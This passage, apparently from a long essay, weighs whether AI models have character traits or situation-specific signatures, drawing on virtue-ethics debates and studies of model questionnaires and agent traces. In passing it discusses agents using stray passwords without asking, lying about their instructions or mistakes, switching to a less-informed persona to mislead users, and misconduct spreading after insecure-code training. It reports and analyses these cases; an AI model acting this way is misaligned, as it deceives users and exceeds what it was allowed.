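Under a rival proposal, a model has only a temperament, which makes some personalities more likely than others. A personality would form in a particular agent as it runs for a long time and builds up memories and habits. The model is compared to a genome, since identical twins share their genes but develop different personalities, and one of them may cheat at poker while the other doesn't. The proposal is speculative and rests mostly on this analogy with people.

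The two views imply different behavior across situations. If post-training selects a character, agents built on the same model should have similar signatures unless their contexts differ greatly, and a tester can learn a lot from short runs. If the model has only a temperament, short runs will reveal general tendencies at most, and two long-running agents built on the same model may develop quite different signatures. Making the model more eager to please might then even make some of its agents less agreeable in particular situations, because the change would also affect which personalities develop.

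A company could compare the views by running several agents on each of two models for some months, each with its own memory. If the agents' signatures differed mainly between models, that would favor a selected character. If they differed just as much between agents on the same model as between models, that would favor the temperament view. Some difference within each model would fit both views, because memories are part of the context that makes one Assistant more probable than another.

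### The argument against broad character traits

Knowing what produced a signature would not settle whether to call it character. Philosophers began to argue about the human version of this question in the late 1990s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* divides the traditional view of character into claims of robustness, stability and integrity. Roughly, an honest person is honest in many different situations, remains so over time, and tends to have other virtues. A signature is stable by definition, but someone whose honesty depends on the situation is not robustly honest.

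Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued from psychology experiments that robust traits are rare or don't exist. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) opens with a caller leaving a phone booth in a shopping plaza as a woman drops a folder of papers in front of him. Alice Isen and Paula Levin staged this scene in a 1972 experiment, where 14 of the 16 callers who had just found a coin in the phone helped, compared with one of the 25 who had not. *Indispensability of character* (2001) notes that Harman relied mainly on Milgram's obedience experiments.

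*Moral character and social science research* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* both set out the argument in roughly the following steps.

1. Virtues and vices, as philosophers traditionally understand them, are broad dispositions that help to explain what people do in a wide variety of situations.
2. If most people had such dispositions, careful experiments would find them behaving accordingly.
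3. The experiments find instead that behavior depends heavily on details of the situation, such as a coin in a phone or being late for an appointment.
4. Most people therefore do not have the traditional virtues and vices.

Harman and Doris accepted that people have "local" traits, which are stable ways of behaving when the same situation recurs. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, gives the example of courage when sailing in rough weather, and *Accounting for Character* mentions honesty with one's family.

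The third step is weaker than it looks. The coin's effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, twice as large as the classic effects that Funder and Ozer calculated, and later attempts to replicate it did not get the same result. Even the sounder experiments usually observed each person only once, so they show that circumstances change what most people do, but not whether the people who helped or refused would have done so elsewhere. Hartshorne and May's research on schoolchildren is better evidence for Harman and Doris's view, because they observed the same children in different settings.

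Harman also argued that people see character everywhere because of the "fundamental attribution error", a tendency to explain acts by the person's character and overlook the circumstances. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that the effects seen in experiments pervade ordinary judgments of people. Even if they did, people might be right about character for bad reasons, so Harman's argument casts doubt on our evidence for character without showing that character doesn't exist.

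### Replies from virtue ethics

The argument provoked a large literature because Harman and Doris used it to question ethical theories that rely on the virtues. The Philosophers' Magazine's *How little we know about character* counts over 50 articles and at least a dozen books and collections on the subject. Some defenders of these theories reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so we should expect most people to lack it. On this view, virtue can remain an ideal, but character no longer explains ordinary conduct.

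Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2002 that Hartshorne and May had not really tested honesty. They counted pocketing change left on a table as dishonest, along with lying to keep another child out of trouble. A child might think that he can keep what he finds, or that loyalty to a friend comes first, and so behave inconsistently by the researchers' standards but not by his own. A fair test would use only acts that both the child and the researcher consider clearly dishonest, and that the child has no competing reason to commit. This is close to Mischel and Shoda's rule that situations should differ in ways that matter to the people in them.

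In 2004, Rachana Kamtekar objected that situationists treat a trait as an isolated tendency to do one typical sort of thing. Drawing on the ancient philosophers, she describes character as the whole way a person reasons about what to do. In one experiment, students training for the ministry were less likely to help a man slumped in a doorway if they were late for a talk. A student's behavior alone doesn't show whether he walked past because he was callous or because he was torn between the man in the doorway and the people waiting for him.

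Nancy Snow went further in her 2010 book *Virtue as Social Intelligence* by building an account of virtue directly on the cognitive-affective system. She treats a virtue as a stable network of thoughts, feelings and motives that responds to what situations mean. A compassionate person may see the same need in a crying child, a lonely neighbor and a rude colleague who has had bad news, and respond to all three. The situations have little in common outwardly, but the person's responses are consistent because he or she interprets them alike.

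Snow's account explains how a virtue can be broad without making people do the same thing everywhere. But the network alone can't make a trait a virtue, since the rejection-sensitive man has a stable network too. The person's own interpretation can't be the only standard either, because a man who never sees anything he does as cruel would then count as consistently kind. Snow's account must therefore also require good motives and a reasonably accurate view of the situation, which are moral requirements that no profile of behavior can supply.

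### Whether a signature is only a bundle of narrow traits

A critic could accept everything psychologists have found about signatures and say that it proves Doris right. A boy who is aggressive when adults warn him and calm when other children tease him has two local traits. Listing more local traits and calling the list a signature doesn't turn them into a character.

The objection is correct about a bare list. If the ten rates in a profile are unrelated, none of them helps predict an eleventh. A signature is more than a list only if its parts have a common source. To test for one, researchers can check whether the proposed source predicts behavior in kinds of situations that weren't used to infer it, and whether changing it alters several parts of the signature at once.

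Agent A asks before it deletes files but uses stray passwords without asking. If it asks because it is wary of permanent losses, it should also ask before overwriting a database or emailing every customer, and it should ask less when there is a backup. If it has merely learned to ask before deletions, it may do none of this. Similarly, if fear of rejection drives both the man's coercion and his tenderness, therapy that reduces the fear should reduce both. If they are separate habits, a therapist would expect to change them one at a time.

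The evidence in people is mixed. Kuper and colleagues found four broad factors in people's responses, which would be unlikely if a signature were a mere bundle. But psychologists still can't predict most of a person's distinctive responses from named traits and features. Much of a human signature may therefore be a bundle, or may have sources that nobody has yet identified.

For language models, there is more direct evidence of common sources. Training a model to write insecure code can lead to misconduct beyond its code, which would be unlikely if its dispositions were all local. Marks and colleagues also describe a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o in which one pattern of activity strongly controlled this misconduct. The researchers could increase or reduce it by strengthening or weakening the pattern, which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

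Other patterns in models do look local. Marks and colleagues report that when they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. The bias may be stable and distinctive enough to count as part of a signature, but it would be odd to call it a character trait, because it seems to serve no aim and nothing about Claude's other conduct follows from it.

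A signature can be evidence of character without being the same thing. The case for calling it character is stronger when one set of concerns explains many of its parts than when each part needs its own explanation.

### Conduct that should vary and conduct that should not

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. This definition requires consistent values but not identical behavior, so a person can write formally at work and casually to friends. Some behavior should vary. A tactful agent is blunter with an engineer who wants a list of bugs than with a beginner showing off a first program. A cautious agent asks before deleting the only copy of a file but not before reading it, since asking equally often in both cases would annoy users.

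For honesty, at least when the truth has unwelcome consequences, the aim is a flat profile, with the agent equally honest in every kind of situation. An agent has good reason to ask less often when there is a backup, but no good reason to lie more often when the truth would annoy the user or expose its own mistake. People disagree about which variation is acceptable, for instance over white lies, and measuring behavior can't settle that disagreement.

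An agent with a flat profile of honesty, meaning it is equally honest in every situation, can still keep things to itself. Suppose a company tells its agent not to reveal its instructions, and a user asks what they are. The agent can say that it has instructions it may not share, or it can claim to have none. Both responses protect the secret, but the second is a lie. Marks and colleagues say their theory predicts that training a model to give untruthful responses of this kind will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. An agent should therefore adjust what it discloses to the circumstances while staying truthful in all of them.

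An agent might also deceive people even if each of its characters is honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob is being honest when he says he doesn't know, but his answer misleads the user about what the model knows. It is therefore safer to require honesty of the agent as a whole than of the character it is playing.

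Standardized profiles can mislead readers about this kind of conduct because they compare an agent with others. In this invented example, the agent always tells the truth.

| Situation | Other agents are honest | This agent is honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty costs nothing | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| The truth will annoy the user | 85% | 100% | 15 points |
| The agent has to admit a mistake | 70% | 100% | 30 points |

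This agent has a pronounced signature compared with the others, although its own conduct never changes. To see whether it is equally honest across situations, we have to look at its rate of honesty in each kind of situation, not its average. An agent that makes a mistake in 2% of its tasks, and lies about every mistake but nothing else, is honest in 98% of its tasks.

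## Whether AI models have traits

A trait score describes AI models usefully only if the models differ on the trait and rank in much the same order from one situation to another. Most researchers looking for such differences have used personality questionnaires written for people. Questionnaires are quick, a model gives much the same answers each time it takes one, and different models get recognizably different profiles. But models could produce stable, distinct profiles without having the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure.

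### Agreeing with opposite statements

Questionnaires on neuroticism include statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The first is forward-worded, meaning that agreement raises the neuroticism score, and the second is reverse-worded, meaning that agreement lowers it. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. But some respondents have a response bias, a tendency to pick one end of a scale or one labeled option whatever the question says. A respondent with a bias towards high numbers will agree with both.

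In this invented example, the respondents answer on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model biased towards high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model biased towards low numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The person who gives the higher number to the first statement gives the lower number to the second, so the correlation between the statements is negative. The model that gives the higher number to the first statement also gives the higher number to the second, so the correlation is positive. With only the first statement, the questionnaire would have given the anxious person and the first model the same score.

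Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, put this reasoning into equations. Write $\theta_i$ for a respondent's trait, $b_i$ for the respondent's bias and $m$ for the midpoint of the scale. Leaving out chance, the respondent's average answers to forward-worded items, $F_i$, and to reverse-worded items, $R_i$, are

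$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

Adding the two averages cancels the trait, and subtracting one from the other cancels the bias. The last two columns of the table use this: the trait is $m + (F_i - R_i)/2$ and the bias is $(F_i + R_i)/2 - m$. If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, the covariance of the averages is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

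The correlation has the same sign as the covariance, so it is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive if they differ more in bias.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlation between forward- and reverse-worded items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. If $\rho$ is this correlation, response bias accounts for $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents, which is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them.

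These are shares of the differences between models, so they would also be high if every model had the same strong trait and only the biases differed. For example, developers might have trained all their assistants to be calm. But the models' estimated traits clustered near the middle of the scale, so strong shared traits don't seem to be the main explanation.

The results are weaker evidence about the most capable models. Of the 56 models, 46 were relatively small open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate separately how much of the variation between proprietary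 models is due to bias.

### High reliability without a trait

Psychologists usually check a test by seeing whether its items correlate. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 if respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. Alpha would be high if the items all measured the same trait, but also if the same bias affected the answers to all of them.

Meyer and colleagues used 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk, in which the proportion of reverse-worded items ranged from none to half. On tests with few or no reverse-worded items, alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would consider very good. On balanced tests, where half the items were reverse-worded, it fell to about zero or below. Across all the tests, the higher the proportion of reverse-worded items, the less closely the models' answers to different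 items agreed, with a correlation of −0.95. For people the correlation was −0.41, and their answers remained consistent with one another on the balanced tests.

Some of the 29 tests were tasks instead of questionnaires, such as a choice between two lotteries. In a balanced task, the riskier lottery might be option B in one problem and option A in the next, which lets testers distinguish a preference for risk from a bias towards one letter. The models' apparent consistency disappeared in balanced tasks too, so using a choice task instead of a questionnaire does not in itself prevent this bias from distorting the results. For example, if a tester always lists "ask the user first" as option A, a model that prefers A may seem cautious.

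Models differ consistently in their bias toward one end of the scale, at least within one questionnaire. This resembles a trait, but the biases were less consistent between questionnaires and tasks. Some models favored the high end and others the low end, so the bias also doesn't look like eagerness to please, which should make models agree too often.

### Self-reports and conduct

Even a questionnaire free of response bias would record only how a model describes itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then set them tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits in people. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Another tested whether the model would change its answer to a moral dilemma when the question was repeated with a user's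 opposite opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Of all links, 68% ran in the expected direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen3 235B result was reliably above chance.

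The percentages for individual models are hard to interpret because Han and colleagues calculated them from repeated answers by the same model under slightly different prompts and settings. They show whether a model takes fewer risks when it rates itself as more self-controlled, but not whether models that rate themselves as self-controlled take fewer risks than other models, which is what a trait score should indicate.

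Another experiment in the study avoids this difficulty by deliberately changing the self-description. Prompts that gave a model an agreeable persona greatly increased its self-rated agreeableness but had only weak and inconsistent effects on how often it gave in to the user's opinion. A self-controlled persona similarly changed the model's self-ratings without reliably changing how many cards it turned over. A developer who adds "you are careful" to a model's instructions and checks the result with a questionnaire may therefore learn little about how the model will act. However, the models in the study are now old, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

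Self-reports may fail because the questionnaires ask about human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation with 300 new items about what assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis of the answers produced five scales, each with a reliability of at least 0.93: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

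Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests. A sample of 300 was rated by 151 people, and three language models rated the full set. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of their replies. The correlation for guardedness was −0.14. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with 25 models this could be chance. Self-rated verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

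The human ratings contained so much error that even perfect self-reports would have correlated with them at only 0.55 to 0.78, but this is still far above the observed 0.09. The results also depended on the form of the question, which is a more serious problem for questionnaires. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four options, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (a correlation of −0.07).

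On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings three language models gave the replies, but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had relied on language models as judges might have concluded that the self-reports were valid.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched self-reports to situations more closely. They took statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, reworded them as general advice, and used each to write everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. After human checks, they had 2,262 dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone asked preferred to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 advised booking at once.

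For the comparison with self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that a model could not simply follow an obvious social norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence of a mismatch, because the midpoint of the scale need not correspond to impulsive advice in half the dilemmas. Stronger evidence is that, within each of the four traits, self-ratings often failed to predict which models' advice would show more of the trait.

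Giving advice is also different from acting. A model that tells a user to book a holiday immediately might still ask for confirmation before spending the user's money.

Bad self-reports don't show that models lack traits, since people who describe themselves inaccurately still have traits. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), a summary of the Google study with the same title, reports that even leading models leaned in quite different directions when people were divided. In Contreras's study, people's ratings of the models' replies correlated at 0.51 with the ratings from language models, so observers could evidently see real differences between the models. To find out whether such differences hold across situations, researchers need records of the same models working on many kinds of task.

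### Traits inferred from agents' work

Zhao and colleagues gathered records of this kind from 345,667 runs on 21 benchmarks. They removed runs that were incomplete, too short, or made with unidentified harnesses or specially adapted models, and kept only models with runs on at least two tasks. To keep the most heavily tested combinations from dominating, they capped each combination of model, task and harness at 30 runs. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models on 12 types of task under 50 harnesses.

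They described each run with 318 features. For 211 of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read 947,383 steps and labeled what the agent was doing, using ten categories such as planning, reasoning and executing. These features recorded how often each kind of act occurred, which acts went together or followed one another, and when in the run they happened. The other 107 came from a program that counts types of words, such as pronouns, polite phrases and expressions of certainty.

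A model that mostly ran on coding tasks, under a harness that asks for written plans, might look like a keen planner only because of its circumstances. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted the following equation to each feature:

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the value of the feature in run $i$, and $\mu$ is a baseline. The next three terms are the average effects of the task, the harness and the model, and $e_i$ is what remains. They then subtracted the task and harness effects from $y_i$. Suppose planning makes up 40% of a model's labeled acts in a run. If the task raises planning by 5 points for the average model and the harness raises it by 15, the corrected figure is 20%, apart from a constant that is the same for every run. The equation includes the model's effect so that a model's habits aren't mistaken for effects of a harness used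 mainly with that model.

The corrected features then had to pass three filters.

| Filter | What a feature had to show | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 318 |
| Stability within a task | A model's average in one random half of its runs on a task predicts its average in the other half (reliability of at least 0.7) | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Models keep a similar order from one task to another (average correlation of at least 0.3) | 118 |
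| Differences between models | The model accounts for at least 10% of the remaining variation between runs | 79 |

The test is almost exactly the one that the definition of a trait requires. Of the 79 features that passed, 31 described what agents did and 48 described the words they used.

Zhao and colleagues set the second filter at 0.3 because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed it. This comparison favors the models, because the human correlations usually concern single acts, while the models' correlations are based on averages over many runs. The third filter allows a fairer comparison because it uses single runs. The share of variation due to the model is 0.24 for the proportion of planning, 0.49 for use of the word "we", and between 0.10 and 0.35 for most other measures. In people's momentary ratings of their own behavior, the share due to the person is similar.

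The arithmetic of averaging therefore also applies to agents. For planning, two averages of 30 runs each should correlate at about 0.90, but even a perfectly measured average would correlate with a single run at only about 0.49 ($\sqrt{0.24}$).

### Six factors

Factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six groups, each made up of features that rise and fall together. The first two groups in the table come from the labeled acts and account for 78% of the variation in those features across models. The other four come from word counts and account for 71% of the variation in the word-count features.

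| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o3 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5 | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
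| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks with phrases such as "let me check" and "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, GLM-4.6 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

To see whether the factors depended on any one task, Zhao and colleagues left out each of the 12 tasks in turn and repeated the whole analysis. The planful and deliberate factors were almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor was the least robust, since it changed considerably without the software engineering tasks and disappeared without the dialogues.

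Scores on the six factors were almost unrelated to the models' self-reported Big Five traits, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Extraversion correlated only 0.07 with energetic writing, although the two should go together. Agreeableness correlated about −0.20 with "responsible" writing, where the correlation should be positive. These correlations are weaker than the 0.30 or so typical of people, as expected, since much of a model's questionnaire score is response bias.

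### What kind of traits these are

The study is the best evidence so far that agents have traits. It covers far more models, tasks and harnesses than any questionnaire study, and its records come from agents doing tasks, not describing themselves. But the names of the factors suggest more than the features measure. A "responsible" model is one that writes as if it were working alongside the reader, and it may still delete a database without a backup. Likewise, Zhao and colleagues point out that the talkative factor concerns the form of a model's sentences, not how much it writes.

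Even the planful factor may be partly a matter of style. The labeling model did not agree well with a human who labeled 56 of the same steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labeling model marked planning in 22 of the steps, and the human marked it in 11. Systematic labeling mistakes could explain why the models differ so reliably, whereas random ones would make the models look more alike. For example, if the labeling model counts any sentence beginning "Next, I'll" as planning, a model that often writes such sentences will seem planful whether or not it plans well.

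The study also counts planning only if it appears in the record. OpenAI withholds the full written reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini, which were among the least planful, so they may have done some planning that nobody outside the company could see.

Factor scores also correlate with release date, which makes them harder to interpret. Newer models tend to be more planful ($r = 0.42$) and less "responsible" ($r = -0.68$). Planful models also succeed at more tasks ($r = 0.38$), and Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that planning helps. It may well, but newer models also tend to be more capable for other reasons. A fairer test would compare models released around the same time, or make one model plan more and see whether it succeeds more often.

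The 12 task types are also less varied than they seem. Just over half of the 27,803 runs come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. Zhao and colleagues divided these runs among six task types, including science, security and software engineering. A model that behaves similarly in all six may be responding to the command line they share. Leaving out one task type at a time cannot reveal this, because the other five still use the command line.

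Above all, the factors reveal little about agents' values. The ten categories of acts don't include asking permission, admitting a mistake or refusing an order, and agents seldom need to do these things on benchmarks that reward a correct solution. Agents A and B, which ask for permission equally often but on different occasions, could have identical scores on all six factors. The evidence therefore supports fairly broad traits in how agents plan and write. We don't yet know whether they also have broad traits of honesty or caution, and finding out would require a different set of tasks.

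### The 61 features that failed the second filter

The most interesting features for someone who believes in if-then signatures are among those that Zhao and colleagues discarded. Their second filter cut the number of features from 179 to 118. The 61 it removed were stable within tasks, meaning that a model's average in half of its runs on a task predicted its average in the other half. But the models' ranking on one task did not predict their ranking on another well.

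Suppose one model checks its work more than most models when it writes code and less than most when it talks with customers, while another does the reverse. The correction for task would not remove this difference, because it subtracts only a task's effect on the average model. Checking would then pass the first filter but fail the second.

The thresholds roughly indicate how large such differences must be. The correlation between tasks divided by the reliability within a task estimates how much of the reliable difference between models carries over to other tasks. For the 61 features, the correlation is below 0.3 and the reliability is at least 0.7, so less than 43% carries over and the rest is particular to the task. Some of the features that passed also leave room for signatures. For example, the proportion of planning has a correlation of 0.52 and a reliability of 0.96, so about 54% carries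 over.

This is not yet evidence of signatures, and Zhao and colleagues did not test for them. They wanted features that a model shows everywhere, so it was reasonable to discard the 61. Some of these features may be weak traits that fell just short of 0.3. The same model often ran different tasks under different harnesses, so in other features the pattern may come from a harness's particular effect on one model, which the correction does not remove.

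The random split is also flawed, because two attempts at the same problem could land in different halves. As with the odd-number programs, a model's response to one particular problem could then be mistaken for a stable response to that kind of task. A fair test would keep all attempts at a problem in the same half. Two tasks were enough for a model to enter the study, but a model with runs on only two would have too short a profile for this test.

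## Whether AI models have if-then signatures

Some of the features that Zhao and colleagues discarded may be if-then signatures, but showing that models have such signatures requires a stricter test. Models must differ in how they respond to particular kinds of situation, and those differences must recur with new examples of each kind.

Suppose a tester finds that models change their answers more often when the user claims to be an expert. If all the models do this to the same extent, the tester has learned only that context matters. If one model changes its answers more often than another whether or not the user claims expertise, it may have a trait. If one changes its answers mostly for self-described experts and another mostly for angry users, each may have a signature. The tester can check whether these patterns hold with other self-described experts, other angry users and other questions.

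A study of a single model can't pass this test, however much the model's behavior changes, because there is no other model to compare it with. A study that only repeats the same prompts can't pass either, because a model's response to a fixed prompt is stable for trivial reasons.

### Ten models and 107,083 words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, come closest to passing, though with words instead of situations. They had ten open models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, how concrete or how moral a word's meaning is. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which produced about 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they then split every rating into parts:

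$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the $k$-th rating of word $i$ by model $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $\tau_i$ is how far the models as a group rate word $i$ above or below that average, $\beta_j$ is how far model $j$ rates all words above or below it, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. The remaining term, $\iota_{ij}$, is model $j$'s own response to word $i$, and corresponds to Lakey's interaction between person and situation. In an invented example, the average rating for excitement is 5, the models rate "storm" 2 points higher, and one model rates everything 0.5 points higher. We would expect that model to give "storm" 7.5. If it gives 6.8 on average, $\iota_{ij}$ is −0.7.

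The interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. It was smallest for pleasantness, at 4.8%, and largest for how masculine or feminine a word seems, at 34.0%. In simulated data without any interaction, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033% of the variance to it, so chance does not explain the result.

Kriegmair and Wulff's terms are confusing in this context. Their "trait", $\tau_i$, accounted for 32.1% of the variance, but it is a property of the word being rated. It is large when models agree that funerals are unpleasant and parties are not, so it isn't evidence about any model's personality. The nearest thing to a trait score is $\beta_j$, which they call "bias". A model that rates every word as less moral than other models do could be a harsh judge or could just prefer low numbers, and we can't tell which from word ratings alone.

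The interaction alone doesn't meet the second requirement, because the five ratings came from the same prompt. A program that gave each word a fixed but arbitrary number would also produce a large interaction. Kriegmair and Wulff ran a better check. They used each model's deviations on 13 scales to predict its deviations on the fourteenth, for words they had not used to fit the prediction. A model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as other models' deviations did. Arbitrary numbers would not be related across scales like this, so the models do seem to differ in how they understand particular words.

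Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that a model's ratings of so many words in effect show how it would evaluate virtually any situation, but this is too strong. They did not sort the words into kinds, so we don't know whether a model that rates "knife" as unusually unpleasant also rates "axe" that way. More importantly, an agent doesn't act on words one at a time. A model could give "delete" a very negative rating and still delete a customer's files without asking. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences in ratings predict behavior.

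Some evidence suggests that models treat questions of the same kind alike. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on questions from four topics, with 1,200 questions per topic, and finds that questions on the same topic produce similar activity. But its method, linear discriminant analysis, uses whatever differences best separate groups the researcher has already labeled. Questions on the same topic also share vocabulary, so the similarity could reflect keywords as easily as meaning. The result also doesn't show that one model differs from another.

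### Changing the context

Several studies put models in different contexts and measure how their apparent personality changes. In PTCBENCH, which uses six places and six life events, Yu and colleagues collected 39,240 records from four models and two agent frameworks. A prompt about a recent divorce lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 11.6, on scales that go up to 60. Claude Sonnet 4 changed even more, and its conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by over 12 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points after prompts about a new relationship or a marriage.

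These models seem to differ in which events affect them, as the first requirement demands. However, the table of average effects is hard to reconcile with the text, because Claude changes less after divorce than after any other event in the table, while the text describes drastic changes. Rises in some traits may have canceled out falls in others, in which case the averages don't measure how strongly a model reacts. Yu and colleagues also did not check whether each model's pattern recurs with a second set of places and events of the same kinds. And since the scores come from a questionnaire, a model may only be describing how a recently divorced person would feel.

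Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities. After a divorce, neuroticism fell by 2.65 points when it had been preset high and rose by up to 6.17 when it had been preset low. They conclude that the preset affects how a model changes under stress. A simpler explanation is that the high preset had already put neuroticism at about 55 out of 60, where it had more room to fall than to rise, while the low preset had put it near the bottom of the scale.

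Both agent frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, but the conscientiousness score of one, AutoGen, fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, where the score of GPT-4o-mini on its own typically fell by about 2. If this result holds up, the harness can change how a model responds to its context as well as how it behaves on average.

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, studied conversations instead of questionnaires. They gave an agent a short description of its personality, such as "reserved, quiet, and reflective", and had it talk to an agent with no such description in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone who was upset. The same description had different effects in different settings. Agents with an anxious personality reached agreement about the artworks in 90%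 of conversations, compared with 30% for calm ones. In the refund dispute, anxious agents never reached agreement, and calm ones did in 10% of conversations.

All of the agreement rates are multiples of ten, so each may come from just ten conversations. If so, the difference in the refund dispute would be a single conversation, while a difference as large as the one over the artworks would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the changes as the kind of adaptation that Fleeson's whole trait theory describes in people. The study may show that a personality prompt has a signature, but it can't show that a model has one because it doesn't compare models.

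Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, take psychology's interactionist view, in which behavior depends jointly on the person and the situation. They varied the personality in the prompt (one of the Big Five traits or none), the role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and the style (emotional, rational or unspecified). GPT-5.2 wrote 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations, or 1,080 per language, and another model rated the personality expressed in them.

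The most important factor differed by trait. The next table shows the estimated share of variance in the English ratings due to each factor. The rest is due to combinations of factors and to chance.

| Trait that came across | Personality in prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
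| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Telling the model to be rational or emotional affected its conscientiousness more than telling it to be conscientious did. The salesperson role made most of the prompted personalities look alike, as we would expect of a strong situation, and only the neurotic salesperson clearly stood out. But these results all come from one model, GPT-5.2. If every other model responded to roles and styles in the same way, none of them would have a signature.

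A model's behavior can also change with context without changing the way a person's would. *Personas Are Not People* describes a study of Reddit posts in which 72–74% of the variation in trait-related language was within individual users. Models given personas did not follow these changes. A model may therefore respond strongly to a role in its prompt but not to changes in circumstances that would alter a person's behavior.

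### What EigenBench's 79% includes

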